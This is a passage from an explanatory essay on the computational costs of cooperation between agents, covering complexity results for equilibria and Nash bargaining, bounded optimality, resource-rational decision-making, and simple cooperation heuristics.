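| 2.5 | Adjusts the weights until all value systems gain about equally | How everyone's behaviour changes with the weights |

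Humans have observed only one inhabited planet, so they could fill in very little of the last column. The gaps are also uneven. Gloor suggests that many civilisations might think of something like utilitarianism, but few would know of a parochial value system from somewhere else. Even if an agent had all the facts, the lists would be long. Ranking interventions for 300 value systems in each of 1,000 kinds of situation takes 300,000 rankings, and an agent can combine 30 interventions in more than a billion ways.

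The final adjustment changes the weights to protect value systems that are hard to benefit. Without it, cooperators would try to create the most total value, and would mostly serve value systems that are easy to benefit. But the new weights change what the cooperators do, so the agent has to predict their behaviour again.

Alice and Bob illustrate this loop. With a weight of 2.03 on Bob's utility, each gained 0.89. Suppose Bob, despite trying to be impartial, always spends 1 unit more on himself than the weight implies. He then gains 1.34, and Alice ends up 0.11 worse off than with no deal. Lowering the weight to 1.77 makes their gains equal again, at 0.87 each, but it requires Bob to give more away. If he reacts by overspending on himself by 1.2 units instead of 1, the right weight becomes 1.71, and his behaviour may then change again.

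With many value systems, each round requires a new prediction of what all the cooperators will do. The process may never settle, because in some problems, such as dividing cakes among three players, no weights give equal gains. The list of cooperators may also change, since agents who expect no gain for their value system have no reason to take part. Gloor calls the procedure "much too impractical for humans to even attempt to approximate" and proposes a far simpler one for practical use.

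### Missing information and missing computing power

An agent may fail to find the best plan because it lacks information or because it lacks computing power. A faster computer alone will not give it missing information, such as what strangers value. If it can assign probabilities to the possibilities, some plan has the highest expected value given what it knows, and it could do better only with more evidence. A chess player who knows the rules and the position has all the information needed to identify the best move, but working it out would take too long.

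The number of possible joint plans grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with 10 options each have 10<sup>10</sup> joint plans, and a computer that checks a million per second would check them all in under three hours. With 20 agents there are 10<sup>20</sup> plans, and the same computer would need about 3 million years.

But a problem with a large number of plans can still be easy to solve. If utilities are additively separable and the weights are fixed, each of the 20 agents can pick the best of its own 10 options, which takes 200 evaluations. Simon's salesman had 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes through 20 cities, yet a method that builds on the best partial routes finds the shortest one in roughly 400 million steps. To show that a problem is hard, one must show that no such shortcut exists, or at least that finding one would be very surprising.

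Complexity theory does this by studying how computing time grows with the length of a problem's description. It counts a method as efficient if the time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to "true" or "false". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for everything in NP. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists, but this is unproved. AI had not settled the question, known as P versus NP, by November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists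 Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

In the results that follow, the description of the problem includes all the relevant facts. Any remaining difficulty is purely one of computation.

### Finding an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy, which may be random, is a best reply to the others' strategies. An equilibrium can be a poor joint plan, and in the donation game the only one is universal defection. Cooperators may still have to find an equilibrium, for two reasons. First, if each party's results depend on what the others do, the natural disagreement point is an equilibrium of the game they would play without a deal. Second, if nobody can enforce a deal, parties who consider only what their own actions cause will keep to the deal only if it is an equilibrium.

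Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. As Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), finding one therefore cannot be NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). It belongs instead to PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions must all exist for the same combinatorial reason. In the standard example, a computer is given the start of a path through a huge network and has to find an end of some path. The path must stop somewhere, but it may be exponentially long.

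A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, allowing for tiny errors because exact equilibria may involve irrational numbers. Two teams extended the result to three players, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to two in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). Roughgarden explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) that the two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the number of options grows. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because computers can solve them in polynomial time, but their players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

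The problem is easier if larger errors are allowed. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error of a pair of strategies is the most that either player could gain by switching. A simple method guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Alice picks any option, and Bob picks his best reply to it. Alice then finds her best reply to Bob's choice and tosses a coin to decide between this reply and her original option. Half the time she is playing her best reply to Bob, and half the time he is playing his best reply to her, so neither can gain more than 0.5 on average by switching. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduces the guaranteed error to about 0.31, the best so far for a polynomial-time method.

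An error that large can make an equilibrium useless for prediction. Payoffs in the donation game run from $0 to $43, so the $5 a player gains by defecting is 0.12 of the range. Every combination of letters, from universal cooperation to universal defection, is therefore an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.12.

The guarantees get worse with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the path problem above takes nearly exponential time, then for any fixed error below 1 there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time method can guarantee that error. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked refutation of a related assumption about logical formulas, the exponential time hypothesis, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes.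 Deng and colleagues point out that the refutation does not directly contradict their assumption, which already allows for savings of that size. The PPAD-completeness results don't depend on either assumption.

### Finding a good equilibrium

A game may have many equilibria, and cooperators want one of the better ones. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) prove in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that even in symmetric two-player games, it is NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, gives every player at least a given amount, or is Pareto optimal.

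Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each player can name a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, one of the formula's clauses, or a safe option. Both choosing the safe option is always an equilibrium, and it gives them 0 each. They get 1 each if they name literals that do not contradict each other. But a player gains by naming a variable if the opponent names its literals too rarely, or by naming a clause if the opponent's literals never satisfy it. The players can therefore get 1 each in equilibrium only by randomising evenly over a set of literals that makes the formula true. If there is no such set, the safe option is the only equilibrium. Deciding whether the players can get more than 0 in equilibrium is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true.

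Approximating the best equilibrium is just as hard in these games. The best equilibrium gives each player either 1 or 0, so a method that always found an equilibrium with even 1% of the best total could be used to answer the question about the formula.

Yet it is easy to find the best joint plan, in which both players name the same literal and get 1 each. This plan is not an equilibrium, because either player could do better by naming something else. Players who can make a binding agreement do not need their plan to be an equilibrium, and neither do superrational players whose choices are linked. In any two-player game with a full table of payoffs, they can search the table for the best entry. All the difficulty in Conitzer and Sandholm's result comes from requiring the plan to be an equilibrium.

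In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan at random, and no player would do better by committing in advance to a fixed action than by following the mediator's advice. A computer can often find such an equilibrium efficiently, but its total payoff may be low. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) shows that in many-player games with compact descriptions, no efficient method can find one with a higher total payoff than the worst such equilibrium, unless P = NP. Maximising the total payoff in these games is NP-hard in general, even without requiring an equilibrium.

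### Dividing things that can and cannot be split

The Nash bargaining solution is easy to compute when the parties are dividing things like money or land. Taking logarithms turns the product of their gains into a sum,

log(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log(*u<sub>n</sub>* − *d<sub>n</sub>*).

If every party has constant or diminishing returns and the set of possible divisions is convex, any division that no small change can improve is the best overall. Standard methods can then approximate it as closely as desired in polynomial time. Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026) note in *Easier, but Not Easy* that, for divisible goods, this problem is the Eisenberg–Gale convex programme. Allowing lotteries makes any bargaining problem convex, but the problem can still be large. A lottery over the joint plans of 10 agents with 10 options each has 10 billion probabilities to set.

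The optimum is much harder to compute when goods are indivisible. Suppose that two heirs place the same values on a list of objects. The product of their utilities is highest when their shares are as equal as possible, so maximising it would also show whether an exactly equal split exists. Deciding whether one exists is a well-known NP-hard problem when the values can have many digits. Maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights would be easy, since each object would go to whoever had the highest weighted value for it. The Nash product is harder to maximise because it also depends on how evenly the gains are shared.

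An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees some fraction of the best result. The usual measure is the geometric mean of the agents' utilities, which is highest for the same division as their product. One method first lets agents own fractions of bundles, which makes the problem easy, and then uses the fractions as probabilities for handing out whole goods. The second stage lowers the expected logarithm of each agent's utility by at most 1/*e*, so the result is at least e<sup>−1/e</sup>, or about 69%, of the best geometric mean. *A Better-than-e<sup>1/e</sup> Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) improves on this very slightly. An agent loses the full 1/*e* only if its fractional bundle combines a few very valuable goods with many minor ones, and the algorithm can then pass minor goods to agents who miss out on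 the valuable ones.

No efficient method can guarantee 100% unless P = NP. *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* (Lee, 2015) first proved a constant upper bound below 100%. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowers the bound from about 93.5% to 92.9%, assuming the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of a labelling problem. That conjecture is now a theorem. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of it among the results that OpenAI released in October. The best possible guarantee is therefore between 69% and 93%.

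These figures are for additive values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. The guarantee can differ considerably for other values or for special cases of additive ones. Aggarwal and colleagues study agents for whom each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods together. In *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2021) let each good have one of only two whole-number values. They find the exact optimum in polynomial time if the smaller value divides the larger, but the problem is NP-hard if the two have no common factor and the smaller is at least 3. Inoue and Kobayashi (2022) study agents with identical values in *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization*. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) reviews results for several broader classes.

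| Agents' values | Guaranteed share of the best geometric mean | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | About 69% | Viswanathan |
| Additive, each good worth more than all lower-ranked ones together | About 71% | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Additive, two possible values | About 97% | Akrami and colleagues |
| Additive, identical for all agents | As close to 100% as desired | Inoue and Kobayashi |
| Diminishing returns, agents may have unequal weights | About 28% | *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* |

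If goods are worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe, even approximating the optimum is NP-hard, as *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) shows.

All these guarantees measure utility from zero, as if the parties would have nothing without a deal. That is reasonable for heirs dividing an estate, but trading partners already own things they value. At the Nash solution, Alice and Bob had utilities of 11.31 and 3.84, with a geometric mean of 6.59. A guarantee of 69% would ensure a geometric mean of only about 4.56, which is below the 5.62 they had without a deal. An algorithm could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still leave them worse off than if they hadn't traded.

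### Teams whose members see different things

Cooperators who agree on the weights may still face a very hard problem. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study teams whose members all want to maximise the same total reward, as cooperators with a shared compromise utility function would. The state of the world changes over time, depending on everyone's actions and on chance. Each member has only its own observations and cannot communicate freely. Two robots pushing a box together are in this position if stopping to exchange messages would take too long.

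A plan for such a team has to specify what each member will do after every sequence of observations it might make. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a three-step plan covers 14 sequences for each member. Each member therefore has 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 possible plans, and a pair has about 270 million. Over five steps, a pair has about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup>.

Bernstein and colleagues ask whether some joint plan reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. For any fixed number of members, two or more, this problem is NEXP-complete if there are fewer steps than possible states. NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can solve this problem, even if P = NP. In the worst case, solving it probably takes doubly exponential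 time, an exponential of an exponential.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles match. Each of the two members sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. They lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their plans describe one valid tiling of the whole grid.

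If the members could pool all their observations, they could plan as a single agent. The single-agent problem is in P if the agent always sees the full state. Otherwise, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), Goldman and Zilberstein show that the team problem is only NP-complete if no member's actions influence what happens to the others or what they observe, and if the members' combined observations reveal the full state.

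Cooperators in unreachable parts of the universe don't need to plan as a team if their utilities are additively separable. Partners who share a city, such as Milwaukee's two playground agencies, are more like the robots with the box, which do need to plan as a team.

### Hard problems with easy cases

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show, on the usual assumptions where needed, that no efficient method can handle every problem of a given kind, but not that a typical problem is hard. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that current tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. By November 2026, Fortnow was running out of examples of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P = NP.

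A better worst-case bound may also make no practical difference. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Real cooperation problems might therefore be much easier than their complexity class suggests, especially if the parties interact in only a few ways. In Gloor's procedure, a better solver can search the packages of 30 interventions faster, but someone still has to find out how much each package is worth to each value system.

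## When more computation is worth its cost

Even if a computer could find the best joint plan, the improvement might be too small to justify the time spent finding it. An agent therefore needs a standard for deciding whether to apply a rule at once or calculate further.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality. Perfect rationality requires an agent to take the act with the highest expected utility at every moment, as if thinking took no time. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually find the act that was best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose a move. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to find the best combination of calculation and act for each decision, which is often harder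 than making the decision. Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs instead of single decisions.

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. Let *M* be the machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* the set of programs it can run, and *E* the set of environments it might meet, each with a probability. The value *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected utility of everything that happens if *M* runs program *l*. The bounded-optimal program is then

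*l*<sub>opt</sub> = the *l* in *L<sub>M</sub>* with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

The world keeps changing while a program runs, so *V* already includes any harm from slowness. The standard covers only programs that the machine can run, so a real machine can always meet it. Comparing cooperative procedures within a computing budget *B* works the same way, except that it uses several parties' gains instead of one agent's utility.

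The best program is easy to identify if the agent just has to choose from a list of rules. Suppose rule *i* takes time *t<sub>i</sub>* and leads to an act with expected reward *q<sub>i</sub>*. With a fixed deadline, the agent should use the rule with the highest *q<sub>i</sub>* among those that finish in time. If each unit of time reduces the reward by *c*, it should use the rule with the highest *q<sub>i</sub>* − *ct<sub>i</sub>*. A five-minute rule with expected reward 12 is therefore better than a one-minute rule with expected reward 10 only if each minute reduces the reward by less than 0.5.

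An agent that does not know when it will have to act can run a quick rule first and then a slower one, keeping the best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. At the arrival rate where both approaches did best, a well-chosen sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware. Two negotiators could also agree on a simple deal at once and improve it until one of them has to act.

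### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to human thinking. For a given situation, the resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

Computation has an opportunity cost, because attention used on one decision is not available for the next. Lieder and Griffiths use the formula to explain how people think. A researcher specifies the problem that a mental ability solves, lists the operations the mind could use and the resources each one uses, and works out the best trade-off. The researcher then compares this prediction with people's behaviour and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

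People sometimes think too much before deciding. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people earned points for a series of quick visual judgments, such as whether more dots were moving left or right. People gathered more evidence before answering than they would have if they had used the strategy that earned the most points per second.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, extend the approach to decisions that affect several parties. They propose it for AI systems that must act among people with conflicting interests, but the formula applies to any bounded agent. A mechanism *m* is a way of reaching an arrangement *x<sub>m</sub>*, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. Party *i* gains Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>m</sub>*) compared with not cooperating. The agent should choose the mechanism with the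 highest expected value of

Δ*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x<sub>m</sub>*) × Δ*u*<sub>2</sub>(*x<sub>m</sub>*) × … × Δ*u<sub>N</sub>*(*x<sub>m</sub>*) − *C*(*m*, *x<sub>m</sub>*).

The first part is the Nash product. The cost *C* covers computation, storing a rule, and getting information from other people.

Treutlein's Alice and Bob can use this formula to choose between a rule and an exact calculation. Suppose their rule is "each spends 2 on Bob". Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4, so their gains are 1 and 0.838 and the Nash product is 0.838. At the Nash bargaining solution, where each spends about 1.85 on Bob, the product is 0.890. The rule achieves 94% of the optimum and falls short by about 0.053, so the exact calculation is worthwhile only if its computational cost exceeds the rule's by less than that.

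If all their resources grow 100-fold and the rule scales in proportion, each spends 200 on Bob. Alice's gain becomes 100 times as large, while Bob's becomes 10 times as large because his utility rises with the square root of spending. The gap between the two products grows a thousandfold, to about 53, but the equation is no harder to solve.

The formula can also be used to value information. Levine and colleagues point out that an expensive mechanism is worth using if the information it reveals raises the expected Nash product by more than the mechanism costs. Suppose Alice and Bob have their original resources, except for a one-in-ten chance that Bob has 3 units instead of 5. If he has 3 and they still apply "each spends 2", Alice ends up with 9, which is 1 less than she could have had on her own. They could avoid this by first asking Bob what he has and then each spending two fifths of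 that amount on him.

| Mechanism | Expected Nash product, before costs |
|---|---|
| Each spends 2 on Bob | 0.60 |
| Ask Bob's budget, then each spends two fifths of it on Bob | 0.79 |
| Ask Bob's budget, then solve for the exact optimum | 0.84 |

Asking about Bob's budget is worth about 0.19, and solving the equation afterwards adds only about 0.05, so here the pair should ask before they consider any harder calculation.

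### Problems with the formula

The Nash product and the cost of computing have no natural unit in common. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 100 would not change the Nash bargaining solution, but it would raise the gap in Nash product between the rule and the optimum from 0.053 to 5.3. An exact calculation with a cost of 1 would go from clearly not worth doing to clearly worth doing, even though the calculation and Alice's and Bob's preferences had not changed.

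One repair is to subtract each party's share of the cost from its own gain before multiplying. If Alice does all the work, the calculation is then worth up to about 0.077 of her units, because

(1.308 − 0.077) × 0.681 ≈ 0.838.

If Bob does the computation, the limit on its cost is about 0.040 in his units of utility. Rescaling Bob's utility now rescales his costs too, so the decision stays the same. The correction also changes how the limit grows with the stakes. With 100 times the resources, Alice should accept a cost of up to 7.7, 100 times her previous limit. The earlier thousandfold increase came from multiplying her gain by Bob's.

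The formula also needs a restriction that the Nash bargaining solution already has. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so an arrangement that left both parties 2 units worse off would score 4 and beat one that left both 1 unit better off. The agent has to rule out such arrangements before comparing products, or at least penalise mechanisms that risk producing them.

Even with these repairs, a higher Nash product does not always mean that everyone gains. "Each spends 2 on Bob" already gives a Pareto optimal outcome, because both spend the same amount on him. Moving to the exact solution gives Alice 0.31 more and Bob 0.16 less, so Bob would prefer to keep the rule even if the calculation took no effort. But if they had started from the deal that gave them 11.5 and 3.45, they could have calculated a deal that gave Bob another 0.29 without leaving Alice worse off. Levine and colleagues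 call the Nash product "mutual benefit", but part of any increase in it may come only from dividing the same gains differently.

For now, an agent could rarely put numbers into the formula. Levine and colleagues say researchers still have to model how accurate each mechanism is and what resources it uses.

### The regress problem

Choosing a mechanism takes computation too. Alice and Bob can learn that an exact calculation would add 0.053 only by doing the calculation, and by then they have already spent the effort. They could make a rough estimate first, but that also takes time, so they would have to decide whether the estimate was worth making. Each decision about how much to think seems to require an earlier one, a difficulty known as the regress problem.

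Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer optimise the program once, in advance, instead of having the agent optimise every decision. Finding the best program may still be hopeless. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which of them plays chess best.

An agent can get close to the best program by learning from past cases, however. Suppose that each rule it learns is at most *ε* worse than the best rule with the same running time, and that its estimate of each rule's quality is wrong by at most *ε<sub>q</sub>*. Russell and Subramanian prove that the program it builds from these rules is at most

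*ε* + 2*ε<sub>q</sub>*

worse than the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error counts twice because the agent may overrate the program it chooses and underrate a better one. For some kinds of rule, the number of past cases needed to make these errors small with high probability grows only polynomially as the permitted errors shrink.

Lieder and Griffiths give a similar answer for people. They think evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good rules for most of the decisions people face, so nobody has to solve the optimisation problem on the spot. Because these processes have limits of their own, Lieder and Griffiths expect even a resource-rational mind to need "heuristics for choosing heuristics". They say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal.

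Learning also lets agents find a good rule once and use it in many decisions. If Alice and Bob expect to make 1,000 similar deals, an improvement of 0.053 per deal adds up to about 53. Research that would be absurd for a single deal may then be worthwhile.

An agent can improve its rule by trial and error only if similar cases recur and it finds out how well the rule worked. Trade between partners in the same city often meets both conditions. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent never observes whether its distant partners cooperated or what they gained, so it cannot correct its rule this way. It can learn from cooperation nearby, but it has to assume that the lessons apply to distant partners too.

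### Learning a rule from other games

In *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023) tested whether people learn rules that suit the games they usually play. They preregistered their hypotheses, recruited 600 people online and divided them into 20 groups of 30. Each person played 50 different games, each against a randomly chosen member of the same group. Each player had three options, and payoffs ranged from 0 to 9.

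The groups differed in 46 of the 50 games. In half the groups, outcomes that were good for one player were usually good for the other (the payoffs came from a distribution with a correlation of 0.9). In the other half, they were usually bad for the other player (a correlation of −0.9). Looking for an outcome that is good for both players takes little computation and works well in the first environment. In the second, looking for the option with the highest guaranteed payoff works better.

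Everyone played the same remaining four games late in the session, in rounds 31, 38, 42 and 49. Each had a risky option that could lead to the best outcome for the pair. If people analysed each game afresh, their earlier games should have had little effect on their choices.

| Comparison game | Chose the jointly best option: common interests | Chose the jointly best option: competing interests | Average payoff: common interests | Average payoff: competing interests |
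|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game with a safe option | 64% | 25% | 5.09 | 3.64 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an extra, poor option | 53% | 34% | 5.52 | 4.04 |
| Best joint outcome is an equilibrium, but its option has a low average payoff | 62% | 32% | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| Best joint outcome is not an equilibrium | 58% | 21% | 5.19 | 3.42 |

People who were used to having common interests chose the jointly best option more often in all four games and earned more on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, each cooperator would have earned one point more by defecting, whatever the other player did.

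Callaway and colleagues also built a model of players whose heuristics give the best trade-off between payoff and mental effort. They estimated the weights given to effort from people's choices in the first 30 environment-specific games, using the same weights for both environments, and then predicted choices in the other 16. The model correctly predicted the most common choice 88% of the time. The best alternative model, in which players reason about each other's reasoning and may care about each other's payoffs, was right 85.5% of the time. Most of this advantage came from the common-interest games, and the difference in the competing-interest games was not statistically significant.

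The results also support learning as an answer to the regress problem. Callaway and colleagues simulated players who adjusted their heuristics slightly after each game, in whatever direction would have earned them more. On the 16 test games, these players did almost as well as players with fully optimised heuristics.

| Way of choosing | Average payoff: common interests | Average payoff: competing interests |
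|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.38 | 4.45 |
| Simulated learning | 6.68 | 5.38 |
| Optimised heuristics | 6.69 | 5.43 |
| Human participants | 6.74 | 5.43 |
| Best possible reply | 7.17 | 5.95 |

Human participants achieved about 76% of the possible improvement over random choice with common interests and 65% with competing interests. Whether the rest was worth pursuing depends on how burdensome the extra mental effort would have been. Callaway and colleagues inferred that burden from behaviour and did not measure it separately, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence that people stopped thinking at the right point.

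### Dividing a budget between breadth and depth

An agent that decides to calculate also has to decide what to calculate. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, study a choice between breadth and depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of separate parties and interactions that the agent represents. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it traces the consequences. In their simple cost model, the agent can afford any combination that satisfies

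*αb* + *βbH<sup>p</sup>* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is its budget, *α* and *β* are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the parties, and the second is the cost of following what happens to them. With a large budget, the greatest affordable depth is roughly proportional to *b*<sup>−1/*p*</sup>. If *p* is 1, an agent that doubles its breadth must halve its depth. If *p* is 2, it loses about 29% of its depth. The true trade-off can be much harsher, because the number of possible plans may grow exponentially with depth.

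Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with a small simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector as well. A sanction reduces polarisation at once but causes resentment, which spreads through the network. The scores below are negative because they measure harm, so a higher score is better.

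| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Also sanction the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, because the backlash through the connector comes later. This loses about 0.32 compared with the better choice. A moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as a single group loses the same amount however far ahead they look, because they cannot sanction the extremists without the connector. A moderator who groups only the two extremists together loses nothing if they look far enough ahead. A simpler model can therefore be just as good if it keeps the distinctions that matter for the decision.

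In this constructed example, Kanwal and colleagues chose the parameters, and the moderator knows exactly how the network works. The example shows that these errors can occur but not how common they are.

Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that some ethical theories resemble different ways of allocating limited computation. In their deliberately simplified picture, an act utilitarian considers many parties in moderate depth, while a contractualist, who asks whether each person could accept a decision, examines a few parties' objections in depth. They conclude that agents with the same values may disagree just because they divide their computation differently. This is a problem for cooperators who share a compromise utility function. Even with identical weights, one might consider 300 value systems briefly while another studies three in detail, and their actions may then not combine into the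 best joint plan.

### When a simple rule is more accurate

Simple rules save effort, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and other proponents of ecological rationality argue that they can also be more accurate than optimisation. A rule that ignores most of the available information can have this advantage if it suits its environment, so it could be the better choice even for an agent with unlimited computation. According to Callaway and colleagues, for example, a player in a game whose opponents use a wide variety of strategies may do best by ignoring the opponents' payoffs entirely.

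An optimiser usually has to estimate some of the numbers in its calculation. Its answer can be wrong because of bias, a systematic error that remains however many data it has, or because of variance, the amount by which the answer would change from one sample of data to another. On average,

squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

A fixed rule may have a large bias, but it has no variance because it does not depend on the data. A calculation that removes the bias can still be less accurate if the variance it adds causes more error than the bias did.

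Suppose Alice and Bob do not know Bob's utility function and have to estimate from past deals how much each should spend on him. The right amount is 1.846, so the rule "each spends 2" is always too high by 0.154 and has a squared error of about 0.024. Each past deal gives them an estimate that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging *n* estimates gives a variance of 1/*n*, so they need at least 43 deals to do better than the rule. With only ten, the average squared error is 0.1. Near the optimum, the loss in the Nash product is roughly 2.3 times the squared error, so the rule loses about 0.05, while the calculation based on ten deals loses about 0.23 on average.

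Callaway and colleagues compared their main model, which had twelve adjustable parameters, with a neural network that could represent a much wider range of heuristics. They optimised both on one set of games and tested them on another. The simpler model earned 6.69 with common interests and 5.43 with competing interests, and the neural network earned 6.65 and 5.45. The extra flexibility neither helped nor hurt much. The two models also used different measures of mental effort, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variance.

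A simple rule stops being more accurate than a calculation once there are enough data, because the calculation's variance shrinks while the rule's bias stays the same. The rule also fails when circumstances change. If Bob has only 3 units, the right amount for each to spend on him is about 1.11, so "each spends 2" is too high by 0.89. The average of just two unbiased estimates would be more accurate than the rule.

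A careful optimiser can also allow for the noise in its data. With ten past deals and Bob's original 5 units, Alice and Bob could average the rule's answer and their own estimate, with weights of about 81% and 19%. This would reduce the average squared error to about 0.019, lower than for either answer alone. But to choose those weights, they would need some idea of how far wrong the rule was likely to be. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore strongest against optimisers that treat rough estimates as exact, and weaker against those that allow for the error in their estimates.

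## Rules for cooperating without communication

Agents in unreachable parts of the universe can't correct a rule by trial and error. They have to choose one by reasoning alone, and it has to be one that agents in quite different circumstances would also choose.

Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, illustrate this with three agents who reason almost identically but have different options and can't repay whoever helps them. One of them can do nothing or clap her hands, which gives money to another agent. Nobody else has to decide whether to clap, but all three face the question of whether to keep money or give it away. If she asks herself that question, her answer is evidence about theirs. A cooperation heuristic likewise has to be abstract enough for many agents to share, even if they end up doing different things.

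### Oesterheld's seven rules

People cannot formally describe even their own goals, so Oesterheld doubts that anyone will soon write down the compromise utility function. He expects ordinary intuitions about fairness to secure many of the gains, and suggests seven informal rules in increasing order of strength. Each replaces part of a calculation. If an action changes party *i*'s utility by Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*, the compromise utility changes by

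*λ*<sub>1</sub>Δ*u*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>Δ*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *λ<sub>n</sub>*Δ*u<sub>n</sub>*,

and an ideal cooperator takes the action with the highest expected total.

The mildest rule is to give up a resource of little use to oneself if it is very valuable to other prominent value systems, and not to hurt them for a comparatively small gain. The agent compares its own term in the sum with the largest of the others, and acts only if the difference is large. This margin protects it against errors in the weights. If it requires the benefit to others to be ten times its own loss, it can overestimate that benefit almost tenfold and still raise the total. But it also turns down good trades. Suppose it has five chances to give up 1 unit, with correctly weighted benefits to others of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It takes only the last two, for a net gain of 46, when taking all five would have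 gained 57. Nguyen and Aldred propose a rule with no margin, which is to help other cooperators' values whenever one can do so more efficiently than one's own. An agent following it gains all 57 if its estimates are right, but has no protection against errors.

Oesterheld suggests that agents should perhaps give extra attention to value systems they rarely get a chance to help, since supporters of those value systems would otherwise have little reason to cooperate. This rule is a simple substitute for raising the weights of those value systems until everyone gains equally. Suppose that 99 of every 100 decisions can help only value system A, by 1 unit each. In the remaining decision, the agent can give 1 unit to A or 0.8 to B. With equal weights, A gets 100 units and B gets nothing. If B's weight is more than 1.25 times A's, the agent helps B in that one decision, so A loses 1% of its gains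 and B gets 0.8 units, the most it could get. The rule goes wrong if the agent mistakes a value system that is hard to help from Earth for one that is hard to help anywhere, because the agent then gives extra help to a value system that may already get plenty elsewhere.

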